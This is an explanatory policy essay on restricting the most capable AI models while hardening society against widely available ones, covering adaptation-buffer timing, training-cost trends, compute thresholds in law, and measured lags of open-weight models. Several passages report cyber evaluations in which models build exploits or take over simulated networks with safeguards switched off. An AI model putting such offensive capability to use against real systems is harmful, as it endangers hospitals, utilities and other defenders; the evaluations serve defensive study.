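# Two-tier strategies for AI misuse: restricting the most capable models while hardening society against widely available ones

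## What the two-tier strategy is

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic would instead give access to more than fifty organisations that build or maintain such software. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted defenders to find and fix the flaws first.

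A two-tier strategy for AI misuse (the deliberate use of AI systems to do harm) restricts only the most capable models, for instance by guarding them against theft or by admitting only approved users. The strategy assumes that the restricted capabilities will eventually reach everyone, and that society will use the delay to prepare. Its success depends on whether the delay is long enough.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a model can leave the frontier without changing, because better ones appear. Training a model produces its weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, retrain it and remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse requests or close accounts, but it permanently gives up that power if it publishes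 them, because nobody can recall the copies. A model whose weights have been published is called an open-weight model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce the weights, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators like this measure because they can estimate it before anyone has tested what the model can do.

Denial means keeping attackers from obtaining or using an AI capability, for example by restricting access to a model's weights or blocking requests for help with a pathogen. Resilience is society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harmful uses of AI that people already have. Faster software updates, stockpiled masks and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA all increase it. A capability is diffused once anyone with modest means can use it without a developer's permission, and resilience is then the only defense left.

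The tier boundary separates restricted models or capabilities from the rest. Where it should sit depends partly on factors outside the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) weighs the exposure a release creates against what the receiving society can absorb, so the same capability may belong in the restricted tier one year but not another.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

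In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner rejects the usual conclusion that society must indefinitely keep dangerous AI models from spreading. She mostly accepts the premises behind it, agreeing that AI is improving at coding and scientific research, that these skills could at some point make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that enough people would try, and that nobody can yet stop them reliably.

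Her objection rests on the fact that training the best model of the day costs more every year, while reproducing a level of performance that somebody has already reached costs less. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. The computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

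Policy can therefore target either the frontier or a fixed level of capability. A frontier target follows the most expensive systems, whatever they can do at the time. A government can use it to track how fast the field is moving by watching the few organisations that can afford such systems, and rising prices keep that group small. A fixed-capability target tries to control a set level of ability, which stays equally dangerous as the frontier moves on. Toner's examples are helping a novice to hack the US power grid or to engineer smallpox in a garage. Misuse calls for fixed-capability targets, because a working attack on a power station does the same damage whether the model that wrote it was the best in the world or two generations old.

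Keeping a fixed capability out of reach then means restricting more and more people. Toner illustrates this with an imaginary nuclear history in which the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps shrinking. At first inspectors need to watch only large stocks and advanced enrichment plants, but eventually they must watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections become more invasive while catching a smaller share of what matters. Real nuclear technology did not develop like that, which is one reason nuclear controls have lasted. Bernardi and colleagues similarly conclude that limits on an absolute level of AI capability would in time fall on small organisations and perhaps on individual citizens, whereas limits tied to relative performance may stay workable.

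How soon this happens is an empirical question, and Toner gives only a rough estimate. She writes that something that requires a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. The argument depends on the cost of the dangerous skill itself continuing to fall, not on that exact number. A fall in the cost of average performance is only indirect evidence that the dangerous skill is getting cheaper too.

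Toner proposes treating the period before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer, in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Some supporters of open release think governments should not intervene, because control would be draconian and would fail anyway, but Toner replies that this does nothing about the attackers. For cybersecurity, she suggests training for the operators of critical infrastructure, defensive tools built on the best models available, and plans for recovery after a major attack. For biosecurity, she suggests DNA screening, better disease surveillance, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many pathogens. Many of these measures involve no AI, and she offers them all as sketches because she is not a specialist in either field.

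Toner thinks that using the best model to defend against less capable ones works to some extent in some cases, and counts it as one part of the preparation. A critic might argue that the frontier is therefore what matters, but this defense is not enough on its own. A better model may find the flaw in a hospital's software and write the repair, but the hospital still has to install it.

### When preparation is in time

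Toner presents the buffer as a diagram. Three durations are enough to turn the diagram into a condition for success, though the notation below is not hers.

| Term | What it measures | Policies that change it |
|---|---|---|
| F, the forecast lead | Time from a clear forecast of a dangerous capability to its first appearance in a frontier model | Testing during development; uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task |
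| L, the lag | Time from that first appearance until the capability is diffused | Security for weights, approval of users, delays before anyone publishes comparable weights |
| A, the adaptation time | Time that adequate defences take to build and install | Early funding, legal duties on operators, stockpiles, early access to the best models for defenders |

If defenders start work on the day of the forecast, they finish after a time A, and the capability reaches everybody after a time F + L. The defences are ready first, or at least on the same day, when

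**F + L ≥ A**

The left side is the adaptation buffer. Toner first describes the buffer as the gap between frontier models and widely available ones, which would be L alone. In her diagram, however, the buffer starts at the forecast, and she also counted from the forecast when she judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models able to help novices make known pathogens. This is why she can name both delaying wide availability and foreseeing the capability sooner as ways to lengthen the buffer.

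A hypothetical example shows how a change in one term can make up for another. Suppose that evaluators forecast in January that frontier models will be able to attack the control software of water utilities within six months (F = 6). An open-weight model matches the first such frontier model eight months later (L = 8). The utilities need twenty months to replace or isolate the vulnerable equipment (A = 20), but the buffer is only fourteen months. Denial alone could close the six-month gap only by extending the lag from eight months to fourteen. Combining policies requires a smaller change from each. If the forecast comes two months sooner, open release comes three months later and a subsidy shortens the utilities' work by one month, the buffer is 8 + 11 = 19 months, exactly as long as the utilities need.

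No single developer fully controls the lag, L, because it ends when any developer publishes comparable weights. One company's restraint therefore lengthens L only to the extent that its rivals are behind it or also hold back. The forecast lead can be zero, or negative if people recognise a capability only after a model with it is in use.

This condition applies only if defenders start work as soon as the forecast is made. If they wait s months, they need F + L ≥ A + s. In the example, water utilities that ignore the forecast and start only when the frontier model appears have eight months to do a job that takes twenty. Some work can't start until the model exists. Anthropic's partners, for instance, could not search their code with Mythos Preview before then. A long forecast lead doesn't help with this kind of work, which has to be finished within the lag.

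A also varies within a society. A browser maker can send a fix to its users far more quickly than a power company can take equipment out of service, so preparation may succeed for one and fail for the other in the same year. The inequality is therefore best applied to one capability and one set of defenders at a time. Preparation that misses the deadline still helps, and a narrow miss is much better than a wide one, because utilities that have replaced half their vulnerable equipment have already reduced the harm an attacker can do.

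### Denial first, or resilience first

Toner wrote against a specific proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want states to keep dangerous AI from what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their nonproliferation policy has three parts:

- **Compute security.** Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips, keep records of where the chips are and stop smuggling. Chips could report their own location and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country.
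- **Information security.** Developers would protect weights against terrorists and against insiders who believe in releasing them. The proposal does not aim to stop the most capable states, because security at that level could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. States would also agree never to release the weights of models with the skill of an expert virologist.
- **AI security.** Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and comes out, and check the identity of customers such as virologists who have good reason to use restricted functions.

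Their best reason for putting denial first is the balance between attack and defence. They would let a technology spread widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and the possible harm is catastrophic. Biological weapons are their clearest case, because a pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. In critical infrastructure, they point to what they call patch lag. Operators may leave software unrepaired for years, sometimes decades, because the system cannot stop running or because the company that wrote the software has closed. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, since an attacker needs only one that they overlooked. In the notation above, they argue that A is so large for some capabilities that no plausible buffer will cover it.

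This is a serious objection to relying on resilience, but it does not make lasting denial feasible. A ban on releasing expert-level virology models targets a fixed capability, so it becomes harder to enforce as more developers can afford to build such a model. Hendrycks and colleagues support their emphasis on chips with a correlation of over 95 per cent between training compute and performance on standard tests. That is good evidence that chip controls affect who can reach the frontier, but it does not establish a minimum amount of compute that a given skill will require a few years later.

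In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for hardening society. They doubt that a model can recognise misuse. A criminal who wants to break into a company can ask one model to collect public facts about an employee and another to write a persuasive email. Each request is ordinary. The harm comes from how the criminal combines the results, and neither model has that information. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore find defences downstream of the model more promising, such as email filters, safer browsers, staff training, and checks on people who order biological materials. These defences also work against attackers who don't use AI.

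Narayanan and Kapoor's best reason for making resilience the main approach is that it limits the damage when a restriction fails. If a society's safety depends on nobody else having a model, one leak, theft or cheaper training method removes the protection everywhere at once. A society that has also hardened its networks and laboratories loses much less. They also argue that restrictions concentrate the market in a few companies and can take useful tools away from defenders, who benefit from searching their own systems for weaknesses, so they would cautiously encourage open releases.

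Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at "at most a few months" in a follow-up essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They also cite the precedent of automated tools for finding software flaws, which have long outperformed unaided people and been free to download. These tools made software safer because defenders used them too. This precedent is fair for companies with security teams, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list as under-defended and at real risk.

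The two camps partly agree on that point. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be fairly resilient, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run". They disagree more about biology, partly because they consider different defences. A cure for a new pathogen may take years, but screening would-be attackers' orders for DNA and equipment could take much less time if governments required it and suppliers complied.

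That last condition is a weak point in the case for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in resilience, which they attribute to the number of agencies, companies and legislators who would all have to act. Slow institutions lengthen A, just as difficult engineering does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

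The two-tier strategy uses measures from Hendrycks and colleagues (secure weights, safeguards and identity checks), but only for as long as they delay diffusion without unacceptable downsides. It shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the main protection must eventually lie outside the model, but differs from them on the value of a delay of a few months. Such a delay could decide the outcome where defences are nearly finished. It is too short to complete defences that need another five years, and it achieves very little if nobody uses the time.

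Later policy documents have moved towards the same combination. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal on open-weight models, argues that there is now a narrow window to prepare, and that preparation should reinforce the governance of advanced AI, not replace it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes societal resilience a separate pillar of its research agenda, arguing that preventing harm at the source is no longer enough. Toner suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation would, if pressed, settle for something like her version, which delays open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt. In public they seem to ask for permanent control, and she thinks this mismatch causes much of the bitterness in the debate.

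She limits her argument to misuse. It does not cover AI systems that escape human control, a danger she doubts society can adapt to in the usual way. Even for misuse, she grants that very fast progress could outrun the buffer. Her argument also does not count against measures aimed at frontier AI. Export controls on chips will not stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement, but they can reduce the number of organisations able to assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier model may require. Features built into chips might likewise help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on advanced AI, even if they do little against terrorists.

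## How fast restricted capabilities become widely available

The lag, L, depends on how people get hold of a restricted capability. They could train their own model, which gets cheaper every year, or download one that a richer developer has published. They could also train a published model further, build better software around it, or wait until the same ability fits into a model small enough for a home computer. The fastest route determines L, so L is much shorter than an estimate based only on falling training costs.

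### Cheaper training

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper because chips deliver more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines both trends under the term compute efficiency. An investment of i dollars produces a model with performance p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h, the price performance of the hardware, converts dollars into operations, and f_a, the efficiency of the algorithms, converts operations into performance. Both functions improve with time, so the same sum buys a better model each year.

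As AI training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance requires less investment, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same investment produces a better model, so whoever spends the most can reach abilities that no model had before. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data needed for training.

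Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with a large company, a medium-sized company and an individual, each spending a constant amount over time. The large company is the first to train a model with some "Capability X". The medium-sized company can do so once training becomes more efficient, and the individual once efficiency improves again. By then the large company has a much better model, so it keeps its lead even though all three now have X. A dangerous capability will therefore normally appear first at one of a few large developers, where evaluators can look for it. Defenders who work with that developer should still have a better model than attackers when the attackers obtain X.

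The lead grows if the leading developers raise their spending faster than everyone else or keep their best algorithms secret. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, compared with less than $5 million for GPT-3 three years earlier. The lead shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling, because extra spending then brings almost no improvement and smaller developers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. At a ceiling, defenders no longer have a better model to rely on, so the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. Pilz and colleagues worry most about biology, because even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker model.

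### How long an attacker would need to replicate a model

A short formula shows how slowly the access effect reaches an attacker who trains from scratch. Let C be the cost of the first model with the capability, B the attacker's budget, and g the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C/gᵗ, and the attacker can afford it when

**t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)**

Suppose that the first model costs $1 billion and the attacker has $1 million.

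| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Time for the cost to halve | Years until the attacker can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 6.3 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 3.9 |
| 16 | 3 months | 2.5 |

These results are calculated from assumed rates of cost decline and are not forecasts. Only the slowest rate is close to the evidence that Pilz and colleagues collected. The computing needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The prices that Pilz and colleagues cite are close to that figure. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of almost four a year. The saving that Mosaic claimed on GPT-3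 is equivalent to a factor of a little over three a year. The rates of 6 and 16 show what would happen if costs fell much faster than in these older examples.

With g = 3, raising an attacker's budget to $10 million shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. Rising costs at the frontier lengthen it. If the leaders' spending doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report it did, each year's new capabilities take nearly four months longer to reach an attacker with a fixed budget than the previous year's did.

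The UK's AI Security Institute measured a far shorter lag in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. In five months, a training cost of $1 billion would fall to about $630 million if costs fell threefold a year (g = 3), or to about $315 million if they fell sixteenfold (g = 16), so nobody with $1 million could have trained such a model. Attackers get the capability this early because a well-funded developer trains a comparable model and releases its weights.

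The formula is still useful for estimating what would happen if all such developers stopped publishing. L would then be measured in years, unless somebody stole the weights or found a cheaper way to reach the same capability. Defenders would have several times as long to prepare.

### A developer's decision to publish

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Z.ai is far richer than the attacker in the formula. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the company had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and its market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July.

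Developers of open-weight models do not have to match the leaders' spending, however. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, which scored 148, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much. If efficiency alone explained this gap, the compute needed to reach a given score would have to fall by a factor of about 170 each year, far more than any of the estimates above.

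Part of the difference may be an error, because Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative. OpenAI may also have used some of its compute on abilities that the index doesn't measure. Followers also have the advantage of knowing that a result is possible before they try to reproduce it, and they can train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation.

Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model after its developer publishes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look. For a determined group, the restricted period still ends on the day of publication if the group can afford to run the model.

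### Further training, better software and smaller models

Further training can also make a published model more capable. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, made its reasoning model R1 by training its V3 base model further. On Epoch's index, V3 (December 2024) scores 133 and the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142. Epoch estimates that total training compute rose by only about a fifth, from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This nine-point gain is larger than the average gap of eight points that Epoch found between the best open and closed models in early 2026.

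An attacker therefore pays only for the additional training. If that training costs $10 million rather than $1 billion, an attacker with $1 million waits 2.1 years at g = 3 instead of 6.3. An old model may also become dangerous long after its developer decided it was safe to publish.

Some improvements leave the model unchanged. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call them non-model gains and describe three sources:

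- Inference gain comes from spending more computing on each problem. One such technique brought Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.
- Systems gain comes from what engineers build around the model. Google's Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and it was the first system of its kind to discover a software flaw that nobody had known about.
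- Asset gain comes from resources that the developer lacked when it tested the model, such as classified data on software flaws. It matters mainly for governments, because few attackers have such resources.

Better software often costs little compared with training, and others can copy the recipe once somebody has worked it out. It does not necessarily narrow the gap between open and closed models. Goemans and colleagues note that complex systems can gain more from a strong base model than from a weak one, which would put the leaders further ahead. But L still ends for a fixed capability, such as building a working exploit, once better software enables a free model to do it, whatever the frontier models can do by then.

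Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, gave a range of other models the code in which Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight models tested on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system recognised it, including an open-weight model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. However, Fort had given them the relevant piece of code, whereas Anthropic had described Mythos as finding the flaw by itself. The choice of model mattered more when Fort used the repaired code. Most of the models he tested still reported a flaw, and only one reliably recognised the repair.

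Fort concludes that the system that selects the code and checks the results matters more than the model. AISLE runs such a system, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the false alarms support it. A small model that flags safe code as vulnerable is little use to an attacker until somebody adds a way to check its results.

The size of a model matters because large open-weight models need expensive servers, and a company that rents servers to attackers may notice what they are doing. No such company can intervene when a model runs on a home computer. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for an average score of 35 per cent on six standard tests fell about tenfold in a year. That score is modest, since the best model in his data reached 52 per cent. For stronger systems, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists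 a finding from August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

Puri also estimated the computing power behind past disinformation campaigns, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, assuming that the attackers used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-centre chips, which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would be enough for any of these campaigns. He concedes that nobody has fully shown that models of this size are good enough for all of them. His result is most convincing for fraud and propaganda, where experiments have found that people struggle to recognise the output of small models, but it does not show that a home computer could run an attack on a power grid.

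### What the measurements show

AISI used two kinds of tests in its July 2026 study. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners and 8 suit experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

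AISI also had the models attack simulated networks without human help. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading cyber models. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range of four to seven months, but this does not change L, because L depends on the best model that anyone can download.

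The open models were also cheaper to run, so an attacker could afford more failed attempts. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its real costs may have differed.

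AISI previously found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed, but the newer range is based on only two open models. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it had fewer of them than of the narrow tasks, and they contained no defenders. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have underestimated them slightly. It also warned that its results do not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advances of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

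CAISI used different tests and also estimated that GLM-5.2's narrow cyber skills match those of Claude Opus 4.6. This agreement makes the estimate of about four months more credible for that model.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models in general ability by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the leading model. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the general gap widened slightly while AISI's cyber gap narrowed.

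Later measurements do not show a clear trend either. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) applied a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and found a lag of six to seven months. This is longer than the lag AISI measured on narrow tasks, but the tests differed, so the gap may not have grown. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

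All these figures probably understate the gap in some respects, because developers of open models may tune them to well-known public tests. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. It also cautions that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance and make the gap look larger than it is.

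The true L, counted from a capability's first appearance, is also longer than the lag measured from release dates. A closed model has its capabilities before its developer releases it, and some leading models are never released to the public, so Epoch cannot include them in its index. Defenders benefit from the extra time only if the developer tells them what the model can do.

### Why an average can mislead

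An average lag of four months is a poor guide to any particular capability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about two months earlier, show that the measured gap depends heavily on the test.

| Test, with scores in per cent | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for known browser flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 |
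| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Repairing faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 99.5 |

Both models score close to the maximum in mathematics and science, so these tests can no longer show much of a lead, a ceiling effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. But Mythos Preview scores more than twice as high as the other model on building exploits. A policymaker who averaged the six rows would underestimate the delay for exploits and overestimate it for answering science questions. A model's lag can also vary by field. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier in cybersecurity but six months behind overall.

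In parts of biology, the lag may already have been close to zero in 2025. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that August, it tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. These scores rule out planning on a comfortable lead in that kind of knowledge, but they do not prove that the models were equally dangerous, because a written test cannot measure everything that matters in a laboratory.

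Some dangerous capabilities may not come from the largest models. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, needed only about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. A university or small company could be the first to develop a similarly specialised model, and might publish it immediately. The capability would then become widely available without any lag, and people watching the large developers would get no warning.

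Results also vary within cybersecurity, where free models could already find some flaws that only a restricted model had seemed able to find, but not others. In AISLE's test, the open-weight model Qwen3 32B recognised the FreeBSD flaw but classified vulnerable code from OpenBSD, another operating system, as safe. Another security company, Vidoc, tested two closed models on the same OpenBSD flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in all three attempts, but GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

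The ability to carry out longer attacks may take longer to become widely available. In November 2026, the testing company Vals compared a restricted OpenAI model with an open-weight DeepSeek model on two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report based on an article in WIRED, gives overall scores of 81 per cent for OpenAI's model and 73 per cent for DeepSeek's. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company to reach another, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of the 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. The overall score therefore overstates how useful DeepSeek's model is for an attack in which every step must succeed.

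Capabilities can also jump suddenly, which average scores can obscure. AISI built a well-protected simulated network called Zero Energy without deliberately including a way through it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were defending the network. Defenders can't use a steady lag of a few months in the average score to predict when the first free model will manage the same thing, because a model slightly below the necessary level may fail every time.

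Attacks do not necessarily begin the day an open model is released. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes between the lag between release dates, the time people take to switch to a new model, and the time until an attack or a defence is in operation. Attackers have to choose targets, break in, keep their access and avoid detection, and defenders have to get their repairs installed. But a criminal group whose tools already run on open-weight models may only need to download the new one, so a hospital cannot assume that the group will need as much time as the hospital needs for its repairs.

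## Drawing the line by training compute

A government that wants to restrict some models, or only to examine them more closely, has to decide which ones, preferably before a dangerous one exists. Most laws so far use training compute for this, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The estimate multiplies the number of chips (n) by their top speed in operations per second (s), the share of that speed they reach in practice (u) and the length of the training run in seconds (t):

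**C = n × s × u × t**

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, but achieves only 40 per cent of that. The training compute is 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that rents out the chips can make this calculation without seeing the model.

The developer can check the result against the model's size and the amount of training text, because training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

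At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, not counting salaries, data or failed experiments. Few organisations can afford that, so a regulator can monitor those few and leave everyone else alone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) ranks training compute as the cheapest of three ways to estimate capability, but also the least accurate. Standard tests are more accurate, and tests for dangerous capabilities are the most accurate, but nobody can run either before the model exists.

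### What the thresholds trigger

| Rule | Threshold in training operations | What a model above it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, weight security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
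| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Public reports on new models and notice of serious safety incidents; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025, amended in 2026) | 10²⁶ | Duties close to California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these rules prohibits a developer from releasing a model merely because it crosses the threshold. Toh and Jain observe that such thresholds determine what developers must do but hardly affect who may use the capability. The rules come closest to denying access in their security provisions. The EU Act, for instance, requires developers of models above its threshold to protect the model and the computers that hold it, which makes theft harder.

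The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, such as its test results or number of users, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends.

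California's law sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. A start-up that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report on it, but only a company with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, even though their models can be as dangerous as those of large companies.

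### A threshold tied to the best open model

The clearest legal attempt to deny access to models based on their training compute came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added model weights to the goods and technologies that may need an export licence. BIS cited the danger that AI would help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and would support powerful cyberattacks. The control covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains.

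Licensing depended on the destination. Companies based in listed allied countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely and outside China and certain other countries. BIS (2025) also regulated weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on advanced chips subject to US export controls. Cloud companies had to watch for foreign-owned customers who might train a covered model in the United States and then transfer its weights to their home country.

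The control restricted possession of the weights but not most use of the models. Approved data-centre operators could still sell access to a covered model over the internet if they kept its weights on dedicated machines and limited how fast data could leave through every connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to copy the weights within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. These conditions would have made theft harder, but a foreign customer with an account could still have tried to misuse the model.

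BIS exempted models whose weights were freely available to the public from the control, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The security guidelines for data centres also stated that they did not prevent intentional publication. BIS judged that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", a phrase *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes from the rule.

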